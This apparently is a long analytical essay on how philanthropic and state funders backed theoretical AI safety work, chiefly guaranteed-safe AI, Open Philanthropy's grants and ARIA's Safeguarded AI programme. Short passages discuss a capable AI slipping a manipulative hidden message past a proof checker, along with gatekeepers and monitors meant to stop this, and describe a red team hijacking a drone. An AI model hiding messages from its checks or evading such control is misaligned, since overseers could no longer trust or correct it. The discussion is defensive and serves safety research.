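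Funding then recovered. The technical safety team at the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. That is over five times the $28 million in the 2024 analysis, although gaps in the 2024 figure exaggerate the growth. A broader measure, which adds computer security and fieldbuilding, roughly doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to the foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

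With a budget of that size, theory could receive a very low share and still get as much money as before. If evaluations had again taken 68% of $150 million, $48 million would have remained for everything else, more than was left in 2023. Theory would have needed only 2.6% of the $150 million to match what MIRI had been getting each year. No published breakdown shows whether it got that much.

The evidence for 2026 is better because two of the grants are large and went to organisations that describe themselves as at least partly theoretical. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power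 the work needs. Resolution combines theory with experiments and has not published the split. If only a fifth of the firm money went to theory, that would be $21.6 million, more than the $14.6 million MIRI received across its four grants.

Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, start the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that Tsimerman founded it in September with Andrew Critch of Berkeley. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Three engineers at the University of Southern California received $400,000 to design "mathematical guardrails" against misaligned behaviour, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026).

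Premise 2 therefore holds for a limited period at most. The field's main philanthropic funder stopped supporting agent foundations at MIRI after its 2020 grant, and theory probably received little funding until at least 2024, when ARIA's programme began. MIRI also changed course in 2024, turning from technical research to communications and policy. By 2026 the funder was almost certainly spending more on theory than it ever had, although an observer in mid-2024 could reasonably have concluded that it had lost interest.

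However, the theory that returned was not guaranteed-safe AI. Resolution is interested in debate between AIs, the mathematics of learning, the estimation of rare outputs, and game theory, in which it includes agent foundations. It hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees under certain assumptions about how training works, but not for neural networks themselves. Its research areas do not include formal verification.

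### Two smaller funders

One foundation's decisions could reflect one team's taste, so it would help to know whether other funders moved the same way. The obvious ones to check are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025. Many of Tallinn's stated priorities are ways to restrict AI, such as liability laws, certified data centres and off-switches, which are neither theoretical nor experimental research. But the list also includes safety specifications for AI, which are closer to guaranteed-safe AI than anything in Open Philanthropy's 21 areas, and Arb Research names the fund among the approach's supporters. Nothing suggests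 that the fund moved from theory to experiments, but a list of current priorities is weak evidence about change, and the estimate does not break down the fund's giving by type of research.

There is less evidence about the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the bulletin, it gives roughly $3 million a year in grants of $5,000 to $200,000, which is less than it used to give. It is in a period of transition and has not published a payout report for a long time. A fund like this can matter a good deal to independent theorists, who need little besides a salary. When it contracts, some of them lose their income, regardless of how its managers view theory. Without recent reports, however, outsiders cannot tell whether theorists lost more than experimenters did.

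The claim that "philanthropists" moved away from theory is thus mostly about Open Philanthropy. It is still important because Open Philanthropy is the field's largest funder, but it reflects the choices of a small staff.

### The case for experiments and the theorists' reply

Open Philanthropy explained its preference most fully in the guide to its 2025 call. It thought that if an experiment can answer a question about today's language models, running a thorough one makes more sense than doing mathematics. Experiments cannot answer some questions, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave. The foundation expected such questions to become more important as AI improves, because there will be more inputs and outputs to search and perhaps more reason to distrust what AI systems report.

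Even then, Open Philanthropy set conditions for research on inductive biases. It asked theorists not to rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, to check that real neural networks do not commonly violate their claims, and to run experiments early, first on toy models and then on language models. The research also had to apply to powerful systems such as language models. A barrier certificate for a grid controller can rest on realistic assumptions about the grid and still fail that last condition.

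The foundation was more critical of research on agency, the subject of agent foundations. It wrote that this work had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that progress had been very difficult and remote from real AI systems. It preferred proposals with some connection to experiments. It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones, the same difficulty it had when it reviewed MIRI in 2016.

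That admission slightly weakens the rest of the argument. The foundation described its whole list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", not as a ranking of what matters most. The list could include little theory because the evaluators had studied it and judged it inadequate, or because few of them were theorists.

The theorists' main reply is that experiments on present models can't provide confidence about far more capable ones before someone builds them. Resolution argues in its launch announcement that researchers can observe how a model behaves in training and tests, where they control the conditions, but need a principled reason to believe it will behave the same way on long real-world tasks, where they don't. In Resolution's opinion, AI companies' methods work until they fail and give little insight into when they will fail. Tsimerman (2026) argues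 more generally, in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology precisely and reproducibly.

Open Philanthropy had already accepted much of this. In the 2025 call it wrote that many current safety techniques would probably break down once AI could outsmart its overseers, and that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of validated theories rather than trial and error. It wanted "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. One important obstacle it named was that fundamental work often takes many years or decades to yield anything usable, but it thought there might still be enough time for such research to make a difference.

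Resolution hopes to shorten that wait by using AI to do some of the work. Its founders point to recent mathematical research by AI models, including the disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. They also argue that theory is better suited to automation than experiments alone. An AI system can generate many plausible research results, and requiring a proof filters out the bad ones much more strictly than requiring a good test score.

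This is the most persuasive argument for funders to reconsider, because it is about speed and feedback, both of which had concerned Open Philanthropy. Resolution concedes that AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at choosing which theorems are worth proving, and that a proof about a simplified model of training never settles how a real system will behave. It therefore plans to test its theories with experiments as it develops them, much as Open Philanthropy asked theorists to do in 2025.

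## Whether there was a gap or a considered refusal

Philanthropists spent little on guaranteed-safe AI before ARIA's programme began, and most of the theoretical work Coefficient Giving supported in 2026 was of other kinds. Low spending alone does not establish a gap, because a table of grants would look the same whether funders had overlooked the work, studied it and decided against it, or paid for it under another name.

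Funders who overlooked this work left a gap if it was worth its cost, while funders who considered and rejected it left one only if they misjudged it. If funders paid for the work under another name, the gap is smaller than it appears in the table, or there isn't one.

A funder can be right to refuse a project that later succeeds. If a project costs $1 million and has a one-in-20 chance of producing something worth $10 million, its expected value is $500,000, half its cost. The right decision also depends on the funder's aims. A government that has to keep a power grid running can count all the savings from a better controller. A foundation that wants to prevent AI catastrophes can't, so it may reasonably refuse a project that the government reasonably funds.

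### Signs that funders overlooked it

ARIA blamed the shortage of research on a belief that guarantees were impossible or impractical, and Dalrymple listed three doubts that the programme would have to overcome. One was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Another was that an AI system trained to meet such a specification would be uncompetitive. The third was that companies might keep using mainstream AI even if both problems were solved.

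ARIA's explanation sounds more like refusal than neglect, since anyone who holds one of these opinions has given the approach some thought. But people often call things impossible without looking into them, and an opinion can be common without any funder having assessed the approach.

The dates make neglect more likely than a considered refusal. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems*, published that September, that building AI to meet proven requirements was the only path to safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. ARIA published the first version of its thesis in February 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" that May in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The component ideas were much older, but foundations had only about five months between the first of these papers and ARIA's thesis to consider the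 combined approach and turn it down.

In early 2025, Quinn Dougherty, a researcher who works on AI-written proofs about software, described Open Philanthropy as out of touch with guaranteed-safe AI and uninterested in it. He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund was not taking part, although some of the position paper's authors were involved in its grant process. He knew of only two sources of real support. One was ARIA, and the other was the Future of Life Institute and organisations close to it, which had money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Dougherty thought that funders could spend more but that the field shouldn't complain.

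This was one researcher's impression, and he had an interest in the field getting more money. It also conflates funders who are out of touch, and so have overlooked the work, with funders who are uninterested and may have considered it and said no.

Open Philanthropy's own documents fit "out of touch" better than a considered refusal. Its 2025 call for proposals left out formal verification and favoured subjects its evaluators knew, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published anything on guaranteed-safe AI comparable to its 2016 review of MIRI.

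One sign of a more deliberate choice is that the NSF programme Open Philanthropy helped to fund in 2023 did not require proofs, so somebody had considered requiring them and decided not to.

### The critics and the replies

Arguments that a funder could have used for refusing are easier to find than a record of any funder using them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave several in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers to test programs on many randomly generated inputs. He therefore knows testing, the rival method, well, and he has also thought a good deal about proofs.

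His first complaint was that even a small language model contains a few billion learned numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those numbers as exact would simplify the mathematics, but computers round them, which can change what a model does. A proof about the exact numbers might then not hold for the model people run.

Supporters mostly agree with this. Steve Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify the model itself, because a gatekeeper would check a proof about each action the model proposes. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, made the same point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She allowed that a world model might contain small neural networks, but none close to the size of a large language model.

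The world model is a harder problem for them. Hatfield-Dodds argued that it only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Dickson made this the centre of a long critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the rest. Dickson also pointed out that companies have spent a great deal on self-driving cars and still have no proof that the cars won't crash.

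Ammann's answer was that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction is imprecise, but if it is true and anything below 50 is safe, it is all the proof needs. Let R be everything the real system can do, M everything the model allows and S everything that counts as safe. The argument then has two premises:

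> R ⊆ M (the model allows everything the real system can do)
>
> M ⊆ S (everything the model allows is safe)
>
> Therefore R ⊆ S (everything the real system can do is safe)

The verifier can establish only the second premise, because the first is a claim about the world. Engineers can make the first more likely to be true by having the model allow more behaviors, but then they have more to prove safe. A model in which the grid can do anything is certain to be correct, but it is useless because nothing can be proved safe under it.

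The dispute is about whether useful models exist between those extremes. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that they do, at least for nontrivial safety properties. Ammann thought that in many valuable areas the science was already good enough, and that AI could help people write the models.

Both sides have argued over the same example, a machine that makes DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that such machines could come with proofs that they won't produce dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought it would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations modeled a single, unusually simple cell for 20 simulated minutes.

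Omohundro replied that they had never proposed to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would reject everything else. It is much easier to prove that the machine follows the list, but the board would still have to work out which sequences are safe. Ammann offered a more ambitious version, in which a program would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it could let the virus in. If no pairing could, the virus would be harmless. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admitted that it was beyond present abilities.

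These replies show that caution can sometimes take the place of knowledge, though it means forbidding some harmless things. That restriction may well be acceptable for a power grid, where engineers know the physics. It almost certainly isn't for conversation, and Ammann conceded that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain.

Ammann also relied on monitors and backup controllers, as Dalrymple had. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea but remarked that these would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it still makes engineering sense to combine a proof that holds under stated assumptions with a monitor that warns when those assumptions fail.

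A related worry was that a clever AI might hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check, such as a message designed to manipulate the reader. Ammann proposed requiring a second proof, that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information, too little to hold such a message. One reader asked how much economically valuable work has provably unique answers. The question matters because a business plan or a piece of software can usually be right in many ways. For such cases, Ammann suggested a weaker rule that would limit how much information the choice of answer could carry.

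Dickson's last objection was that a customer may have a valid proof about a device but no way to know that the physical device matches it, down to the wiring. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a distant server. Ammann suggested using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but conceded that people would also need hardware that nobody had tampered with.

### What the critics wanted funders to do

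None of this was advice to refuse funding. Hatfield-Dodds began his talk by saying that he was not against formal verification and wanted it in the field's portfolio. Dougherty still objected to the talk's title, asking how the approach could be overrated when most funders were not even lukewarm about it. He also asked whether Hatfield-Dodds thought it already had too much money or only feared that it soon would.

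Hatfield-Dodds answered that he had been speaking to academics considering a move into AI safety, and that by "overrated" he meant that the supporters' claims were often unrealistic. He had no strong opinion about the total level of funding, but he preferred projects that strengthen existing practice, which he thought were much more likely to produce useful results than attempts at a new paradigm.

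A funder who took his advice would have paid for some of this work, probably better tools for verifying ordinary software. It would have been warier of ARIA's original plan, which began with a new mathematical language for modelling almost anything. Dougherty accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that Tegmark and Omohundro had overstated their case, and he regarded guaranteed-safe AI as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

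Another of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints matters more for a foundation. He wrote that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Supply chains and electricity grids are worth improving, but a foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes would want to know how a verified grid controller helps with an AI system that deceives its developers.

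Ammann replied that infrastructure without exploitable bugs would be harder for a hostile person or a rogue AI to attack. Proofs could also help rivals cooperate without having to trust each other, because each could check that the other was keeping an agreement. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the prospect of more secure software but did not consider it an AI safety agenda in itself.

Dalrymple had originally hoped for much more. He used a simplified game-theoretic model to show how competing AI powers might all have an interest in using superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. He looked for a route that would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. This plan would have directly addressed the risk of catastrophe. But by May 2026 Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme turned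 towards making society more resilient. A foundation that doubted the plan in 2024 would have had a respectable reason for refusing to fund it, and events since then have made that reason look stronger.

### Verified systems under other names

Governments paid for proofs about real machines long before anyone spoke of guaranteed-safe AI. The best example is HACMS, the DARPA programme that tested seL4 in a helicopter. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme tested its results.

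The programme began with a Red Team of professional hackers, who had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it could never misuse its memory in the ways many attacks exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. They also proved that a valid message, once received, would eventually reach the motor controller. The new software had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The Red Team got another six weeks and full knowledge of the design, but could not break in.

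In the next, harder test, the researchers added an unverified camera application, as a real manufacturer might, and used the verified microkernel seL4 to keep it apart from the flight software. This time they gave the Red Team complete control of the camera's side of the computer. The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't get out of their compartment or disturb the flight. The same methods worked on a Boeing helicopter, whose safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

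These results are impressive, but they have the kind of limits Dickson had in mind. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. An enemy could still jam the radio. Fisher and colleagues also describe tests of CompCert, a program that translates code for machines and comes with a proof of correctness. Testers found bugs in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware, but none in the verified core after six years of computer time.

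HACMS came close to guaranteed-safe AI in its method. Its later vehicles even had a small verified monitor that overrode the other software if the aircraft was about to leave its permitted area, much as a gatekeeper would. But the programme dealt with conventional software, and its model of the world hardly extended beyond the computer. It did not show that anyone could prove things about a learned controller and a national grid. ARIA evidently saw the connection, since its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) names Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, as its incoming chief executive.

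Other public funding varied in how closely it related to guaranteed-safe AI. NSF's programme on safe learning systems dealt directly with learned components. Researchers at INRIA, the French public research institute, developed CompCert. UCLA (2026) announced a $5 million contract under DARPA's expMath programme, which aims to speed up mathematics. The programme's benefit to AI safety would be indirect.

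Philanthropists, meanwhile, took an interest in machine-checked mathematics. The trading firm XTX Markets and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy opened the AI for Math Fund in December 2024. It called for better tools, data sets and training for people who use AI in mathematics. Constantin (2024), in *AI for Math Fund announcement*, specifically encouraged applications on proof assistants (programs that check proofs and help people write them) and other tools for formal verification. Tom Kalil, the head of Renaissance Philanthropy, hoped the work would also help with "the synthesis of verifiable code", according to *Announcement AI for Math Fund*.

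The fund attracted 280 applications and supported 29 projects with grants of up to $1 million. The University of Cambridge, which hosts one of the projects, reports that XTX doubled its funding from $9 million to $18 million because so many of the proposals were good. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) announced a further $13.5 million, most of it for a round that closed in March 2026. Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX, separately gave $10 million to support the proof assistant Lean and Mathlib, the largest library of computer-checked mathematics. These sums total $41.5 million, about half the value of ARIA's programme.

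Not all of that money should be counted as funding for guaranteed-safe AI. The fund pays for finding and checking proofs, which the approach needs, but the approach also requires work that mathematicians don't have to do, such as modelling a power grid and deciding how much risk of a blackout is acceptable. The fund also opened after ARIA's programme had begun, so it doesn't rule out an earlier gap.

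AI companies have invested in the same part of the problem. Ammann cites work on training AI systems to write formal proofs, including systems from Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Proof checkers are useful for this training because it is hard to get a wrong proof past them. Dougherty thought the companies were doing it to show off or to improve their products, with no particular plan for safety. Their motives affect which tools get built, though not whether the tools work. A company that wants a model to be good at mathematics has little reason to build a tool that lets grid engineers specify what must never happen.

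### Who was paying by 2025

Arb Research's Shallow Review seems to contradict Dougherty. Its list of funders for guaranteed-safe AI includes Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the two he singled out for their lack of interest. It also names Manifund, a website through which donors back small projects.

Only one grant from Coefficient Giving clearly fits the description, and it is small. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* records $100,000 for Atlas Computing, a non-profit that studies how formal specifications might steer future AI models. ARIA's programme is about 800 times as large. The entry uses the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy, which suggests a date before November 2025. The grant paid Atlas Computing to explore several topics in AI safety and develop proposals that somebody might fund later. A funder that had firmly rejected the approach would be unlikely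 to pay for such work, though the small sum suggests that Open Philanthropy was not convinced of it either.

Atlas Computing raised more from other funders. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* lists $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, since February 2025, $360,000 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation since March 2025, and $805,000 through a donor-advised fund since April 2024. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose holder can recommend gifts without appearing as the donor, so the public can't tell who was behind the largest sum. Still, some philanthropist was supporting an organisation in this field at about the time ARIA's programme started, and on a larger scale than Open Philanthropy.

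Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly the review covers the field. Its entry on guaranteed-safe AI refers readers to the NSF programme that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. The entry also names LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, which appears under a separate heading for "Scientist AI", an attempt to build AI that models the world without pursuing goals of its own. Coefficient Giving is also among the funders listed under that heading. The review could therefore reasonably include Coefficient Giving, while Dougherty, who had a narrower field in mind, could reasonably call the foundation uninterested.

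Timing may explain why the Survival and Flourishing Fund is on the list. Dougherty was writing early in 2025, and the review covers research up to the end of November. The fund held its only grant round of the year between those dates (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025) and could have started funding guaranteed-safe AI then. It could also be on the list because it made a grant to an organisation with several lines of work, in which case its attitude to formal proofs need not have changed.

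Work under other names therefore accounts for some of the apparent shortage. The NSF programme is the largest example on the philanthropic side, and it began before ARIA's. But very little money went specifically to the combination of world model, specification and verifier, so Dougherty's complaint still largely holds.

### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

The case that funders made a mistake has grown stronger in one respect. People used to object that proofs take far too much labour. seL4, for example, has about 10,000 lines of code and needed some 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues report an estimate that designing and writing the program took two person-years, proving it correct took 11 more, and work on the team's tools took another nine, which is more labour than most companies would accept.

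By late 2026, AI systems could prove research-level theorems in a form that a computer could check. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark had predicted a revolution in automatically proving facts about code. In early 2025, Ammann noted that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. A funder who turned the approach down solely because proofs were too expensive was wrong about where costs were heading, and could have seen some of this evidence.

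But critics had mostly given another reason. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help prove theorems, but he doubted that it would soon help build accurate models of the world and state what counts as safe. He expected major help with those tasks only from AI far beyond human ability. Progress in mathematics does little to test that prediction, because a famous conjecture has already been stated, usually in a short form that other experts can read. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means to operate a hospital safely.

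Even software can be difficult to specify. Fisher and colleagues compare the seL4 microkernel with the CompCert compiler. A compiler's specification is easy to state: the translated program must behave as the original did. They suspect that seL4 took much more work partly because a microkernel has no comparably brief specification. Even if an AI system supplied the whole proof, people would still have to read the specification and decide whether it described what they wanted.

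Ammann expects this problem to become more prominent. As proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will then have to inspect. Dougherty had long held a similar view, that a mismatch between the specification and the world does more damage than one between the specification and the program. So the field's supporters and critics are closer on this point than their exchanges suggest, though they disagree about whether better tools can make the inspection manageable.

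A decision ARIA made also counts against the idea that philanthropists should have paid for proof search. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would more likely than not have chosen nobody, because he expected AI companies to produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. A foundation that declined to fund such work in 2024 would have saved its money and still seen much of the progress happen.

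AI companies had less reason to build languages for describing physical systems, or tools that help engineers find mistakes in a specification. The AI for Math Fund was not looking for these, and Open Philanthropy's call did not mention them. If philanthropists left a gap, it was most likely here. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson thought this part of the approach was the least likely to work, so a foundation that had listened to them was mistaken only if such tools can be made useful for systems as messy as a power grid.

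## What the state money bought

ARIA began with tools for checking specifications and languages for describing physical systems, the areas where philanthropists were most likely to have left a gap. Its first call for proposals, in April 2024, offered theorists up to £3.5 million, about 6% of the programme's £59 million.

### The plan and its price

Dalrymple divided the original programme into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools would include a language for world models and specifications, a proof checker, and an interface for engineers who aren't mathematicians. A single organisation would use the machine learning money to adapt frontier AI systems to write models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could certify. The applications teams would then try to get an organisation such as a grid operator to use the result.

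Dalrymple put theory first because most of the plan depended on it. He had planned to leave applications until last, but he moved a preliminary round of applications work up to second after readers of the thesis questioned whether the tools would be useful in practice.

ARIA budgeted for each part in a separate call. It estimated £1.9 million for a second phase of theory, from September 2025 to September 2026. In February 2025 it invited proposals for software infrastructure and human-computer interfaces, with a budget of £14.2 million according to *ARIA*, a notice to applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA also offered £3.4 million for social science, according to another notice from the same organisation, including work on how people affected by a system should agree on an acceptable risk. The largest single award, £18 million, was for machine learning. That leaves £21.5 million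 of the £59 million for everything else.

| Part of the original plan | Budget | Share of £59 million |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first year | £3.5 million | 6% |
| Theory, second phase (estimate) | £1.9 million | 3% |
| Software infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2 million | 24% |
| Social science | £3.4 million | 6% |
| Machine learning, main award | £18 million | 31% |
| Remainder: applications, early machine-learning proposals, other costs | £18 million | 31% |

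Only the top two rows, 9% of the total, are theory in the strict sense. Counting the software infrastructure and interfaces as theory would raise the share to 33%, and adding the social science would raise it to 39%. But that stretches the word too far, because a database for proofs is a product built on a theory, and a study of how citizens weigh risks belongs to another subject.

The theory budget was also smaller than one earlier philanthropic grant. Its two phases total £5.4 million, roughly $7 million, while Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was $7.7 million.

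### What ARIA asked theorists to do

ARIA's common modelling language had to join descriptions of quite different systems. One of Dalrymple's examples was a lockdown during an epidemic, which changes when people use electricity. Different teams would probably have written the epidemic and grid models in different notations, and the models would have to fit together well enough for someone to prove something about the combination.

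Uncertainty makes this difficult. ARIA suggested representing it by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose forecasters agree only that the chance of a sudden drop in wind tomorrow is between 10% and 30%. Suppose also that a controller fails one time in 1,000 if the wind drops and never otherwise. Its probability of failure tomorrow is then between one and three in 10,000, and a cautious verifier has to use the higher figure.

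When chance and ignorance enter at several stages, their order matters too. An opponent who calls a coin toss in advance is right half the time, but one who sees the coin first is always right. If a modelling language doesn't preserve that order, a verifier that relies on the language may certify an unsafe system.

ARIA also wanted the language to handle a neural network of about 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. A network of that size is enough for many controllers but not for language models.

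### Who the theorists were

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards but lists 22 projects. If it kept to the original £3.5 million, the average award was about £160,000. The leaders' earlier work suggests the following division by field. Programming-language semantics, in the second row, is the mathematical study of what programs mean.

| Previous field | Projects | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 10 | Bonchi, Capucci, Corfield, Gambino, Gogioso, Hadzihasanovic, Master and Mihejevs, Myers, Sobocinski, Zanasi |
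| Programming-language semantics | 6 | Kammar, Kavvos, Rajani and Orchard, Silva, Staton, Yoshida |
| Control and verification | 4 | Abate, Calinescu, Giacobbe, Komendantskaya and Atkey |
| AI alignment | 1 | Kosoy |
| Complexity science | 1 | Rosas |

Several of these placements are debatable. Staton and Bonchi both use category theory to study computation, so each could go in either of the top two rows. Atkey specializes in programming languages, and Gogioso came from the categorical study of quantum theory. Moving any of these four would still leave alignment with one project. The only other candidate for alignment is Rosas's project on computational mechanics, which some alignment researchers have used to study what language models represent.

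Some of the verification projects are close to the core of guaranteed-safe AI. Giacobbe's project is about supermartingale certificates, which rely on a quantity that never rises on average, like the function B that bounded the grid's probability of failure. Giacobbe wants such certificates for requirements stated in temporal logic, a language for claims about the order of events, such as "after every fault, the power eventually comes back."

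Vanessa Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", is the clearest case from alignment. Kosoy works at ALTER, a non-profit, and had been developing the learning-theoretic agenda for years before ARIA existed. The agenda and the ARIA programme have credal sets in common but use them differently. In simplified form, with K as the credal set:

Kosoy's idealised agent chooses the action whose lowest expected reward over K is highest, while ARIA's verifier accepts a controller if its highest probability of failure over K is at most p.

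Kosoy's rule is about how an agent should act when it can't settle on one set of probabilities, while ARIA's is about when people should let a machine act. A mathematician could work on both at once, which helps explain why an alignment researcher was in a programme about power grids and supply chains.

### Revival or recruitment

ARIA mostly recruited academics from established fields. Twenty of the 22 projects have leaders from category theory, programming-language semantics, or control and verification. These fields have their own conferences and journals and never depended on AI safety philanthropists. Platzer, Aiken and Kumar, who won the three verification grants in the 2015 competition, lead none of the projects, and neither does Fallenstein, who led MIRI's project in that competition.

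ARIA wrote the call to attract such people. It listed 11 themes it would welcome, most of them from category theory, and said the list was meant to encourage researchers already working in those areas. Dalrymple's original thesis cited papers by at least five later project leaders besides Kosoy (Abate, Hadzihasanovic, Komendantskaya, Staton and Zanasi). Applicants had to explain how their proposal differed from what they would have done without ARIA, and the agency was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time.

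ARIA's programme shared MIRI's ambition to prove things about an AI before trusting it, so it could still be called a revival of that ambition, rather than of a group of researchers. But MIRI's theorists studied idealised agents, including ones that rewrite themselves, while most of ARIA's were designing ways to describe and check engineered systems. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) called the programme a "novel pathway". Even Kosoy's project isn't clearly a revival, since Kosoy was already pursuing the agenda before ARIA became involved.

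Premise 4, that the state funded the same kind of work as philanthropists had, is therefore true of one theory project in 22 if the comparison is with agent foundations. The four control and verification projects more closely resemble Platzer's 2015 grant and the NSF programme, but philanthropists had never built up that work enough for the state funding to count as a "revival".

### What the theorists have published

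ARIA wanted the projects to lead to a single dissertation-length document, with one lead author, that defined the new languages. In May 2026 Ammann still described it as something the programme aimed to deliver.

Some individual results have appeared. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a category theory project, posted *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Ammann includes in the programme's reading list. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from the state it should settle into. If the measure keeps falling as the system runs, the system is stable. Finding one by hand for a whole power grid is infeasible, so it would help to find a function for each part and combine them.

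A simple example, of a sort long familiar to control engineers, illustrates the problem. Two regions of a grid disturb each other, and V₁ and V₂ measure how far each is from running steadily. Neither measure is ever negative. Two engineers, one for each region, prove the following:

> V₁ changes at a rate of at most −2V₁ + V₂.
>
> V₂ changes at a rate of at most −2V₂ + V₁.

A disturbance in either region dies down on its own, but a disturbance in the neighboring region increases it. Adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ changes at a rate of at most −(V₁ + V₂), so the total disturbance dies away. Neither engineer had to study the inside of the other's region. If the effect of the neighboring region were three times as strong, the bound would be V₁ + V₂, which is positive, so the sum would not show that the disturbance dies away. A general theory of when the parts can be combined would be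 useful for grids and aircraft whether or not they contain any AI.

Other papers by project leaders on the reading list appeared too early for ARIA's funding to have contributed much. *Neural model checking*, by Giacobbe and colleagues, came out in 2024, within months of the programme's start. A paper by Abate, Giacobbe and others on using neural networks as Lyapunov functions dates from 2021. These papers show why ARIA would want these researchers, but they are not evidence of what its money has achieved.

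### The cancelled machine-learning award

ARIA paid up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals for the £18 million machine-learning award. It set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and planned for the winner to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025). The award would go to a non-profit with strong security and governance. Dalrymple had reasoned that methods for making an AI system meet a given specification could also help someone with a harmful specification.

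Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple mentioned to both Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop the process immediately. Dalrymple hadn't thought of that but quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved it on a call. ARIA announced the decision on 28 November 2025.

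Dalrymple had come to expect AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities because every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he predicted. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a trend over four or five models rather than one surprise.

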